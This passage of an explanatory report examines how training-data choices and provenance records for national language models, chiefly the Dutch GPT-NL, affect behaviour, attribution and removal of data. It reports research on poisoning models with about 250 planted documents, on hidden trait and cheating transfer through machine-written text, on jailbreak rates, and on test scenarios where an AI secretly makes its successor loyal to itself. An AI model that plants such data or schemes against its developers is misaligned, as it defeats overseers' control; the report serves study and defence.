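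Filtering seems to work less well on general tendencies than on specific facts. Removing every page about a virus stops a model from explaining it, but a model can learn to be insulting without any particular page. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies from 2025, led by Pratyush Maini and by Li, that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. Both teams suspected that a model has to learn what harmful behaviour looks like to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. This is a guess based on a handful of experiments. If it is right, filtering would do little to stop a government chatbot from giving insulting or prejudiced answers, which are more likely than instructions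 for a weapon.

### Dropping or adding text about AI

The clearest exception is in how models answer questions about how AI systems behave. The web has many stories about machines that deceive or overpower people, and a model prompted to act as an AI assistant might imitate those machines. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested this with 4,174 questions that each offer an AI system two courses of action. In one question, the system is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the system's own values.

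The team compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. It added invented documents to the training text of two models, making up about 1% of that text. In these documents, AI systems faced such choices and behaved either badly or well. The team wrote documents to match the questions drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

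| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may mean only that it had little preference. Adding bad examples moved the score to about chance on the article questions and had no effect on the others. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, even on questions they didn't match. Removing AI text also helped, but much less than adding good examples, and it meant discarding about 9% of the corpus. The evidence that good examples improve a model's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that bad ones worsen them. All of this evidence comes from single multiple-choice questions and one training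 run per model.

### What these filters say about provenance

Both teams selected text by searching for words, so a developer with no records of where its documents came from could have done the same. The experiments show that the choice of training text matters, but not that good records produce better behaviour.

A developer who does have records could try to get the same effect by dropping whole sources, such as virology journals or AI discussion forums. That would discard the harmless papers in those journals and miss copies on other sites, just as filtering by web address missed republished New York Times articles. Dropping sources can also make a model behave worse. When Fan and colleagues removed sites that had opted out, the filtered model became worse at resisting false claims.

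Permission to use a text is an even poorer guide to whether it is harmful. Copyright expires, so a project that accepts only freely usable text collects old books and newspapers, along with the attitudes of their time. Van Oort and colleagues kept such material in the Dutch corpus because of its historical value. Source records are most useful for removing text whose wording doesn't reveal the problem, such as text that a machine wrote or an outsider planted.

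### Showing the model where text came from

Pretraining normally treats a joke about Apple's chief executive and a biography of him as the same kind of text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website in front of each document. The model didn't have to predict the name but could use it to predict the text that followed. They removed the names for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. A model trained with the names until the end did worse on ordinary prompts than one trained the standard way, averaging 50.3 against 55.7 across ten tests of knowledge and common sense.

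A model of 1.6 billion parameters scored 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens, with the last tenth of the text unlabelled. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. A one-point gain is small, but reaching the same score with a third less text could matter a great deal to a project that runs out of Dutch or Norwegian text. All the experiments were in English, so a project in a small language would have to test this itself.

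Labels also let the developers influence the model after training. With Wikipedia's name at the start of the prompt, the labelled model's output scored several times lower on an automatic toxicity test than a standard model's output with no name. On a common-sense test without worked examples, the labelled model scored 53.6 with the name of 4chan (a forum notorious for offensive posts) in front of the question, 54.7 with no name and 60.9 with the name of a children's trivia site. Invented names that sounded suitable also helped. This is the best evidence that source labels can improve behaviour, although the team did not study whether the effect remains after post-training.

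It is less clear that the benefit comes from the source itself. When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, the average score stayed the same. Labelling each document with a topic written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography", did almost as well, at 56.6. The model seems to benefit from knowing which documents belong together, whatever the label. Random strings still require a record of which pages came from the same site, while topic labels require only the text.

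The saving also depends on how people use the model. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) put full web addresses in front of training documents. Their model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard one trained on 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, the final scores were 46.9 and 46.7, which is no real difference. The team could not reproduce the two-stage method of Gao and colleagues, perhaps because it used different data and tests. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study with artificial languages, also found gains on long prompts but not on short ones. Its explanation is that a model used to labels becomes worse at working out the kind of text from a few words. That is a drawback for a public chatbot, since many people ask short questions.

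Labels also have to be detailed. In *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a quality score rounded to a whole number made no difference, while the same score in steps of a tenth worked as well as web addresses. If this holds for Dutch, collection names would probably be too coarse, since a single label for the municipal council documents would cover more than a third of the Dutch text. Labelling those documents by municipality and year would divide them much more finely, and the councils have both on file.

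### Two sources that disagree

Suppose a corpus contains four statements about when the ferry between two villages stopped running. The municipal register correctly gives 1962. Three travel forum posts, all copied from the same mistaken source, give 1958.

A model trained on these statements without labels learns roughly how often each answer occurs, so it answers "1962" about a quarter of the time. (A real model would also pick up hints from the style, since a register doesn't read like a forum.)

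With labels, the model can learn that the register gives 1962 and the forum gives 1958, but the labels don't settle which year is right. If someone asks the question without a label, the model again answers 1962 about a quarter of the time. If the developer puts the register's label before the question, the model almost always answers 1962, but only because the developer already knew which source to prefer.

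A better reader would judge the sources by their record on other facts. Suppose the rest of the corpus agrees with the register on 95% of other local facts and with the forum on 60%. Suppose also that 1962 and 1958 are the only possible years and were equally likely at the start. A reader who recognises the three posts as copies, and so counts them as one, would give 1962 a probability of

(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 0.93.

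A reader who mistook the posts for three independent witnesses would still reach 0.85.

| Training text | Prompt | Chance of answering "1962" |
|---|---|---|
| Without labels | Question only | 25% |
| With labels | Question only | About 25% |
| With labels | Question with the register's label | Nearly 100% |
| With labels, and the model weighs track records perfectly | Question only | 93% |

The last row is the only one in which labels make the model more accurate without a developer choosing a source for each question.

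### Can a model learn which source is reliable?

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a model can to some extent learn which sources to trust. They took a dataset covering 4,000 famous people and gave most of them random strings as aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Two other random strings served as source tags. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag were always right and those with the other were always wrong. If a definition with the reliable tag gave "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers to questions about "xyz" fitted her.

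In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases under both tags, with no questions to show which were right. All of these definitions were correct. Afterwards the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the previously reliable tag. Nothing else distinguished the two groups, so the tag's history must have changed how much the model learned from later text.

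The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it grew with model size. It disappeared when a tag was right only half the time. With tags that were 95% reliable, the model followed them even when they were wrong, learning false definitions under the good tag better than true ones under the bad tag. Labelling a source as reliable can therefore help a model learn that source's mistakes too. The team can't explain why a brand-new tag did better than the reliable one in one test.

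This fine-tuning experiment used artificial data and tested agreement rather than truth. The good tag had influence because the text it marked agreed with the rest of the training text. In a corpus where the ferry forum outweighed the archives, the forum would look like the reliable source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the same worry about popular conspiracy theories.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested whether marking useful training text helps a model learn it. They trained models on invented biographies. An eighth of the text described people who each came up about 100 times, and the rest was filler about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, few of whom came up more than once. The filler cut the amount of useful knowledge the model could store by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful biographies reduced the loss to a factor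 of two, although nobody told the model what the marker meant.

The filler consisted of facts that came up too rarely to learn, like the serial numbers on shopping sites, rather than false claims. The marker helped the model use its limited capacity on facts that recur. That is useful, but it doesn't prove that labels help models learn from reliable text, and it isn't evidence about the ferry example. Repetitive filler did no harm, which is mildly reassuring for a corpus full of court rulings with the same headings.

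### How much weight models give to labels

Telling a trained model in the prompt that a source is unreliable may not be enough to make it ignore the source. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading advice from a predictor with a stated success rate. Both moved towards the advised answer even when the stated rate was 0%, which should have moved them away from it, and they moved further at 1% than at 5%.

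Models can rely too heavily on a label that training has tied to particular answers. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to use a tag that pointed to an answer. The models followed the tag 97 to 100% of the time, even when it was the invented word "Florp". The researchers withdrew an earlier, more striking result because they couldn't reproduce it and hadn't recorded which software versions produced it.

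Together these results suggest that labels work best when a model is trained on them and can learn what they imply. But errors in the labels would then also have more effect. If source labels were wrong as often as the licences that Longpre and colleagues checked, training on them could teach a model to rely on the wrong text.

Developers could label harmful content as well as sources. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes models trained on harmful text tagged with a special marker, along with rewritten versions and examples of refusals. In ordinary use, the safest models were those trained with these measures from the middle of pretraining. Starting at the beginning worked best with SafeBeam, a method of generating text that uses the marker to steer away from harm. Labeling harmful text requires judging what it says, because knowing its source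 isn't enough.

Giving each source a single rating is also too crude. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites earlier work with real news outlets in which a source's credibility depended on the claim. A municipal register is good evidence of when a ferry stopped running, but much weaker evidence of why people stopped using it.

### Repeating riskier collections less often

GPT-NL repeats its riskier collections less often, which none of the other national projects discussed here is known to do. Van Oort and colleagues say the aim is to reduce harmful output, but they report no measurement of whether the practice does so.

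The national library and four archives supply 4.1 billion of the corpus's Dutch tokens, or 11%. If the team repeated those tokens half as often as the rest, their share would fall to about 6%, and the model would still train on plenty of nineteenth-century opinion.

The effect of halving a source's share is hard to predict. Tice and colleagues found that changing 1% of the text had a large effect, but that 1% was written specifically about the behaviour in question. The studies of toxic text suggest that removing some of it from the training data can make later safety training less effective.

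Repeating safe collections more often also has a drawback when text is scarce. The Dutch team was already repeating its Dutch text beyond the point where repetition helps much. If it used less text from the archives, it would have to replace it with new text or repeat the council minutes even more. A project with more text therefore has much more room to favour its safer sources.

The team publishes the risk level of each collection, so others could test the method by training one model with the adjusted proportions and one without, then comparing how often each produces offensive text.

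### Does later training wash out the effect?

Sceptics can argue that the pretraining corpus matters little to how a model behaves, because developers shape behaviour mostly after pretraining. In its simplest form, the argument is that training on a few million well-chosen conversations would outweigh any differences in the corpus.

The results of Tice and colleagues contradict the simple version of the claim. They gave all four models the same further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples.

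But after the further training, the model that had seen bad examples unexpectedly did better than the ordinary one. The comparison also favours pretraining, because the safety conversations dealt mainly with users' harmful requests, while the test was about deception and the pursuit of power. The team left out reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards correct solutions, which large developers now use heavily. Longer and better-targeted further training might have closed the gap.

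Other studies suggest that some effects last better than others. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned a set of values from the start of pretraining. Further training on 60,000 chemistry lessons lowered all the models' scores on tests of values, but those that had started earliest still scored highest. Starting early did not protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Direct attacks succeeded about 2% of the time before the chemistry lessons and 20 to 60% of the time after them. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the lessons brought the rate back to about 2%.

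Missing knowledge seems to be the most durable effect, as the biology experiment shows. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also cites two studies in which later training had more trouble removing behaviour learned in pretraining than the other way round. The objection is therefore too strong as a general rule. It may well hold for subtle differences, though, and a corpus with thorough records differs far less from the same corpus with poor ones than the corpora in these experiments differ from each other.

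Pretraining text can also have a large effect when it is added late, which matters to countries that build on foreign models. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens. Half of these were examples of good conduct, which made up about 0.1% of all the model's training text. After post-training, it chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for a model that had seen such examples throughout. A country that adds its own text to a foreign model is also adding a small share at the end, and that text may have more effect than its size suggests. But court rulings and council minutes are not written to teach a model good conduct, so one shouldn't expect a similar effect from them.

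Training on the good examples lowered average scores on seven general tests by two to four points. A model trained on them throughout pretraining dropped from 85% to 74% on school science questions.

### A fair test of provenance

Testing whether source records improve behaviour would require training models on the same text with either detailed or sparse source records, then comparing their behaviour. A brief search of recent preprints found no such study, though one may exist elsewhere. Each of the experiments above changes the text itself, measures general ability, or uses artificial sources.

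A fair test would need at least four models trained on identical documents: one with no labels, one with the true sources, one with the same source labels shuffled among the documents, and one with topic labels that a program had derived from the text. After ordinary post-training, the researchers would test all four for false claims, prejudice and harmful answers. If true sources did no better than shuffled ones, the model would not be using them. If they did no better than topics, a developer could get the same benefit without keeping records. Testing the effect of dropping sources would need a separate comparison between removing a tenth of the corpus by source and removing the same amount by content.

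The four-model test is affordable. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 chip-hours, and they had the resources for only one run of each. Running each of the four models three times would take 240,000 chip-hours, or about $480,000 at $2 an hour, slightly less than Norway's experiment with publishers' text. The Dutch public corpus would suit the test because it has nearly as many tokens as those models were trained on, and its builders know which organisation supplied most of the Dutch text.

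## Does provenance help to find tampering and remove data?

Nobody has yet shown that source records make a model behave better, but people need the records themselves for some jobs. An investigator who suspects tampering wants to know who supplied a text. A project that gets a withdrawal request has to find every copy of an item, including any that a program has translated or reworded.

Suppose the national project trained a speech recogniser on the recorded interview with the dairy farmer from near Drachten, trained a language model on its Dutch translation, and released both models. A year later, she writes to the archive to withdraw.

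### Planted documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to change the behaviour of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a certain share of the training text, which would make large models hard targets. The planted behaviours were simple, such as producing gibberish in certain circumstances, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. The models were also small by current standards. Even so, a national project can't rely on the size of its corpus for protection.

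Spot checks don't help much either. If a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 planted ones, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of them.

This favours sources whose contributors the project knows. Anyone can put up a few hundred web pages, but planting 250 false rulings in the Dutch court collection would mean getting them past the courts' publication process. Books printed a century ago are safer still, because they were written before language models existed.

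But a record of who delivered a collection doesn't show who wrote it. The Dutch public corpus takes its computer code from GitHub and its translated transcripts from YouTube, and anyone can open an account on either site. Council papers may include letters from residents. A useful record would therefore note who could add text to each source, and when. If a new version of the model misbehaved, investigators could start with the open sources and whatever the project had added since the previous version.

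Projects can also detect changes made after collection. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. If the archive publishes the hash of a transcript, anyone can compute the hash of their own copy and check that the two match. A digital signature also identifies who vouched for the file, because only the holder of a secret key can produce that signature.

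Neither a hash nor a signature proves that a text is true, or that it was harmless when the archive received it. If a web page is already poisoned when a crawler hashes it, it will pass every later hash check. If a farmer misremembers the year the village dairy closed, her signed transcript will have the wrong year too.

Hashes also stop matching the source files once a project cleans its text. The GPT-NL team removes harmful language and replaces personal details, so the model trains on a different version from the one the court or council supplied. To connect the two, a project has to hash the text before and after each cleaning step and store the hashes together.

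In the farmer's case, hashes let the archive find exact copies of her transcript in other collections, even under another file name, but not the Dutch translation. The archive should also check her request against the signed consent form before deleting anything, because false requests are another way to tamper with a corpus.

### Text that a model wrote

Machine-written text can look harmless and still change a model that trains on it, as Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the animal. When they trained a copy of the original model on the numbers, it chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than it otherwise would. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way.

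Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, ran an experiment closer to what corpus builders do. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase 1,000 ordinary sentences, such as one about how microscopes work. In one condition they told the model to love a particular animal, and in the other they didn't. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the original meaning.

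A fresh copy trained on the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on the neutral ones. The difference was 11 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 for wolves and elephants, while the result for owls was too uncertain to establish a difference. When the paraphrased text insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18 points.

Reading the text therefore can't replace a record of which model wrote it. The model's name isn't enough, because the same model wrote both sets of text, once with instructions to love dolphins and once with neutral ones. A proper record would also include the exact version, the instructions and the settings.

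The risk depends heavily on how closely the model that writes the text is related to the model that learns from it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured this with small open models. When writer and learner were the same model, 97% of the learners ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison model, and the median gain was 35 points. When they came from two unrelated model families, 14% did, and the median gain was 2.5 points.

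The effect may be fragile even between closely related models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they trained a small add-on to the model, but not when they trained all the parameters. It also mostly vanished when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the parameters, though in a much smaller model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that new abilities and a tendency to cheat also transferred, not just animal preferences, but that the result depended on the exact set-up.

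Better detection could make provenance records less important. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find hidden signals without knowing the trait in advance. Earlier prevention methods required that knowledge.

The GPT-NL team admits machine-written text only if it is a translation or rewording of a traceable source. Van Oort and colleagues intend this rule partly to limit "leakage" from the models that write the text, but it can't do that, because it would have admitted every paraphrase in Gisler and colleagues' experiment.

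The danger to GPT-NL itself is probably small. The team used Phi-4, a Microsoft model, to reword the Wikidata sentences, and MADLAD-400, an open translation model, for the YouTube transcripts. It trained GPT-NL from scratch, so the model is not closely related to either. The team also names both models and publishes its code for converting Wikidata, which a later investigator could check. But Microsoft also used machine-written text to train Phi-4, and the Dutch records don't cover that text.

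A project that builds on a foreign model has more reason to worry. If Ukraine's team used another organisation's modified version of Gemma to reword its texts, that model and the one trained on the texts would be closely related, and the effect is strongest between closely related models. Using a model from a different family to reword the texts is an easy precaution.

The record has to show that the Dutch text is a machine translation of the farmer's Frisian transcript. Otherwise the archive could delete everything filed under her number and still leave her story in the corpus in Dutch.

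### From an answer back to its sources

Suppose someone asks the national model about farm life near Drachten and the answer sounds a lot like the farmer. The farmer may want to know whether it came from her interview.

One way to find out is to search the training data for the words in the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of American models with public training data. It compares an answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens the model trained on. Reading that much text for each answer would take far too long, so the team made an index in advance that sorts every passage by its opening words, like a dictionary. The program looks up the longest exact matches, keeps those with long runs of unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about four and a half seconds per answer.

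Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove the document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the phrase elsewhere. The tool can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in longer passages of computer code broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer came first. If the national model retells the farmer's story in its own words, a search of this kind will probably miss her interview. A public search tool could also help her neighbours find the interview, a risk Liu and colleagues mention for personal information in general.

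Influence functions try to estimate cause directly. They ask how much the model's answer would change if the model had never trained on a particular text. Retraining the model once for every text would answer this, but nobody can afford it, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients. A text's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's error on the text. For a training text *z* and an answer *z′*, the score is

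*I*(*z*, *z′*) = *g*(*z′*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *g* is the gradient, and the Hessian *H* measures how sharply the average error curves as the parameters change. A high score means that learning the training text moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

In a model with only two parameters, the answer's gradient might be (2, 1) and the gradients of two training texts (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without *H*, the first text scores 2 and the second scores 1. But if the error curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, dividing by that curvature cuts the first text's score to 0.5, below the second's. In a real model *H* is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it, and their choice of approximation affects which texts score highest.

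In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method picks out the right texts. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of English from Common Corpus, then trained others without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They focused on cases that only the model trained on all the text got right, presumably because of the sentences the other model lacked. A good method should rank those sentences near the top.

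For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For words such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences for facts mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris but not France.

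At that level of accuracy, influence functions can suggest texts for a person to check, but they are a poor basis for paying authors or telling the farmer that her interview was responsible. The experiment also didn't test whether they can identify a source. The team selected sentences by their grammar and the names in them, and didn't use the collection names that Common Corpus attaches to its documents. A further experiment could leave out a whole collection, such as one archive's papers, and check whether the scores identify it.

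### Removing a person from a trained model

The surest way to remove the farmer's interview is to train the model again without it. Repeating GPT-NL's six months on 88 chips would cost roughly $770,000 at $2 per chip-hour, to remove an hour-long interview that makes up perhaps 9,000 of the 549 billion tokens in the training data. The first Apertus used up to 4,096 chips, according to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*. No project will retrain for one person, but a project that lists what each version trained on can collect withdrawal requests and leave those items out of the next version.

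Researchers have looked for methods that take less computation than retraining, which they call machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (*Position*, 2026) argue that the term should apply only to removing the influence of a precisely specified set of data, so that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without it. Many methods called unlearning only stop a model from producing text about a subject. Under the stricter definition, unlearning depends on provenance, because someone has to specify which data to remove.

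In *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a user quotes terms under which the Apertus developers will regularly publish a file of hashes that reflects people's deletion requests. Anyone running the model can use the file to filter personal data out of its answers. The blog post *apertus why fully open matters more* (2026) reported in June that the file was not yet available. It needs careful design, because if it contained plain hashes of phone numbers, anyone could hash every possible number and find out which people had asked for deletion.

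*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test for the speech recogniser. The researchers trained a recogniser on 100 people reading English aloud and then tried to remove five of them. To check for traces, they trained a simple program to tell from the recogniser's internal signals whether a speaker had been in the training data. If its accuracy on new recordings of the five is near 50%, the program is guessing.

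| Recogniser | Word error rate, five withdrawn speakers | Word error rate, people never in the data | Accuracy of the tracing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 7.7% | 60.1% |
| Retrained without the five | 11.1% | 7.1% | 52.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.6% | 6.6% | 64.4% |
| Ok and colleagues' method | 9.6% | 7.3% | 52.6% |

Gradient ascent reverses the training on the withdrawn recordings, so that the model gets worse at them. The recogniser then got nearly every word wrong for the people who had withdrawn, and the tracing program found them more easily than before. With this method, the farmer would lose the use of the system and still be recognisable as a former participant.

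Ok and colleagues instead changed how the model represents the five voices internally, while continuing to train it on everyone else's speech. The tracing program then did no better on the changed model than on the retrained one. In word errors, though, the changed model was closer to the original than to the retrained model. The test is also small, and a better tracing program might find what this one missed.

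The method works only if the archive knows which recordings are the farmer's and has kept the other speakers' recordings. Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025), in *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, point out that most unlearning methods need the remaining data, which a project may have deleted or may not be allowed to share. Their method needs only the withdrawn recordings, but it preserves the model's other abilities less well.

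Evidence for language models is weaker. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) mentions an attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, but later researchers still found traces of them in the model. In their review *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) concluded that tests on the model alone can't show that removal will survive later updates or extend to external stores such as a search index. Knowledge can also survive because other texts contain it. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that named both halves of a fact, the score on such facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. A model may therefore retain the farmer's story if the farmer also told it to a local newspaper.

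### Keeping each owner's text in a separate part

Developers can also plan for removal before training. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a shared model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. They then kept that model fixed and trained a separate module for each of seven other datasets, using 50 billion tokens per module. A component called a router decides which modules handle each word. Because no other part of the model has trained on a module's data, deleting the module removes that data's influence completely.

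Across 31 tests, the combined model averaged 52.4, against 42.4 for the shared model alone. When the team deleted the news module, the model got worse at writing news and barely changed elsewhere. In a smaller experiment, the modular model scored 47.8, below the 51.5 of a model trained on all the data together with twice as much computing. With equal computing, the modular model was slightly ahead.

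This could suit GPT-NL's contributors. The news publishers' 20 billion tokens are not far below the 50 billion that each FlexOlmo module used. If a publisher had its own module, TNO could remove it when the publisher left, instead of blocking output or continuing to pay. Copies of the publisher's articles in the shared model would remain. Old versions of GPT-NL would also remain on customers' computers, though GPT-NL's controlled licence lets TNO tell those customers to update.

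A module for each speaker is not feasible, since 50 billion tokens would be more than five million interviews like the farmer's. A project could put all the interviews that people may withdraw into one module and retrain only that module every year. Judging by the shared model's training time, a 50-billion-token module would take about 1,800 chip-hours to train, or some $3,700 at $2 an hour. But a national collection of interviews is much smaller than 50 billion tokens, and a module trained on so little text might not learn much.

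Developers can also create removable parts in an existing model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving dangerous knowledge into parts that the developers cut out before public release. That method removes knowledge by subject, and the model still needed some ordinary unlearning afterwards, so it would do little to help remove one person's interview.

### What a consent form can promise

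Finland already has a national system for withdrawals. Its Donate Speech campaign collected about 3,600 hours of recordings from volunteers, and the Language Bank of Finland's *Donate Speech datasets (puhelahjat) for research use* draws every user's attention to removal requests. Under the bank's *Resource-specific data protection terms and conditions (puhelahjat)*, whoever receives the recordings becomes legally responsible for the personal data in them. Companies must keep a public record of how they process that data, according to the *Privacy Notice or Controller's record of processing activities*. Under the *LICENSE Commercial use*, they must also delete the speech once they have no legal grounds to use it, and document the deletion for the bank on request.

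The Frisian archive published the farmer's interview under CC BY, so it has no such list of recipients and can't use the licence to make anyone delete a copy. Its options for helping her depend on where the interview has gone.

| Where the interview is | What the archive or project can do | What it must have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Archive's recording and transcript | Delete them | The number that links her consent form to her files |
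| Dutch translation in the national corpus | Remove it from the next release | Which transcript the translation came from |
| Copies that others downloaded | Ask for deletion, or require it if the licence allows | Who received a copy |
| Speech recogniser | Unlearn her voice and test the result, or leave her out of the next version | Which recordings are hers |
| Language model | Leave her out of the next version and filter answers until then | Which documents each version trained on |
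| Customers' copies of the models | Send them the new version | Who has a copy |

An archive can truthfully promise to delete its own files, to pass the request on to every recipient it knows of, and to keep the interview out of future training. It should add that existing models may retain something of the interview until their makers replace them, and that no one will be able to retrieve some copies. This is consistent with EU data protection law, under which withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful. The archive shouldn't promise that a model will retain nothing of the interview, but if it has tested an unlearning method on its recogniser, it can report the result, including how many speakers the test covered.

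The archive could also hold each interview for six months before releasing it to anyone. During that time, the farmer could read the transcript, talk to her family and withdraw the interview completely, because no model would have trained on it yet.

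## Whose values does a state-selected corpus carry?

Anyone can work out whose words make up the whole corpus from the same records that let an archive find one farmer's interview. Van Oort and colleagues publish a token count for every collection in the Dutch public corpus, so adding them up takes a few minutes. The result matters because supporters of national models often claim that a model trained on a country's own text will fit that country's society.

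The linguist Marten van der Meulen makes this claim for Dutch in *Dutch Needs Its Own AI Models* (2026). He grants that commercial chatbots write Dutch well, but says they struggle with Dutch and Flemish culture because they learned mostly from English text. He finds this particularly undesirable on topics such as politics and gender relations. He says the government commissioned GPT-NL partly to get a "culturally embedded" alternative. He cites no test of how well either kind of model understands Dutch culture.

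### Who wrote the Dutch text

| Who produced the text | Billion Dutch tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal and provincial councils | 14.1 | 39% |
| Government departments and agencies | 5.5 | 15% |
| Courts | 2.3 | 6% |
| Parliament | 1.3 | 4% |
| EU institutions | 0.7 | 2% |
| Belgian companies (bylaws in the official journal) | 0.7 | 2% |
| Writers of a century or more ago, from the national library and four archives | 4.1 | 11% |
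| YouTube speakers, translated by a program | 6.2 | 17% |
| Wikidata, turned into sentences by programs | 1.3 | 4% |
| Schools, researchers and websites | 0.2 | under 1% |

Public bodies produced about two-thirds of the Dutch tokens. Most of the people who wrote this text were officials, councillors and judges doing their jobs. They don't all agree, but they rarely write about friendship, religion or cooking.

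The largest body of ordinary speech is the translated YouTube collection, which the team added partly to widen the range of authors. The informal Dutch in the public corpus therefore mostly reflects the habits and opinions of people who were speaking English or Spanish.

The corpus also has almost six times as much English as Dutch. About three-quarters of the English comes from out-of-copyright books and newspapers, which contain four times as many tokens as all the Dutch text.

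The project also licenses roughly 25 billion tokens from news publishers and other partners, which it doesn't publish. When these are included, the share from public bodies falls to about 39%, and journalists supply about a third. Most of the recent Dutch commentary is therefore in text that outsiders can't read.

The corpus leans towards the writing of officials, though nobody intended this, because the project's licence rules favour old books and the papers of public bodies. Public bodies publish their papers anyway, and one agreement can bring in billions of tokens. Small websites dropped out in the licence checks, and the larger ones supplied only about 0.1% of the Dutch text. Van der Meulen lists Surinamese Dutch and the regional dialects among the varieties that still lack digital sources, and council minutes are unlikely to contain much of either.

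Van Oort and colleagues made a more deliberate choice about old text. They avoided Reddit and most of the web partly because such sources can be full of discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions. They kept the archives for their historical value despite similar content, and advise other developers to inspect them before use. The decision is defensible, though it means the corpus includes the opinions of newspaper editors in 1900 but not those of forum users in 2020.

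### Do national models know their own country better?

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this claim directly in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. By "sovereign" they mean models that domestic organisations build with local data as an alternative to the dominant American ones. They gave ten models between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions about each of six countries, taken from sources such as naturalisation tests and school exams. One question about Korea asked which festival was not among the four major holidays of the Joseon dynasty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

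| Questions about | Home or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85 | 82 | 46 |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95 | 98 | 82 |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 72 | 88 | 38 |
| Thailand | Typhoon | 46 | 73 | 47 |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3, from Sweden | 61 | 95 | 62 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on questions about its own country. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 are the most informative cases because their makers started with Llama 3 8B and trained it further on local text, which did not improve its results on these questions. Local text seemed to help in Korean, where HyperClovaX beat two other large foreign models, one French and one Chinese, by about 15 points each.

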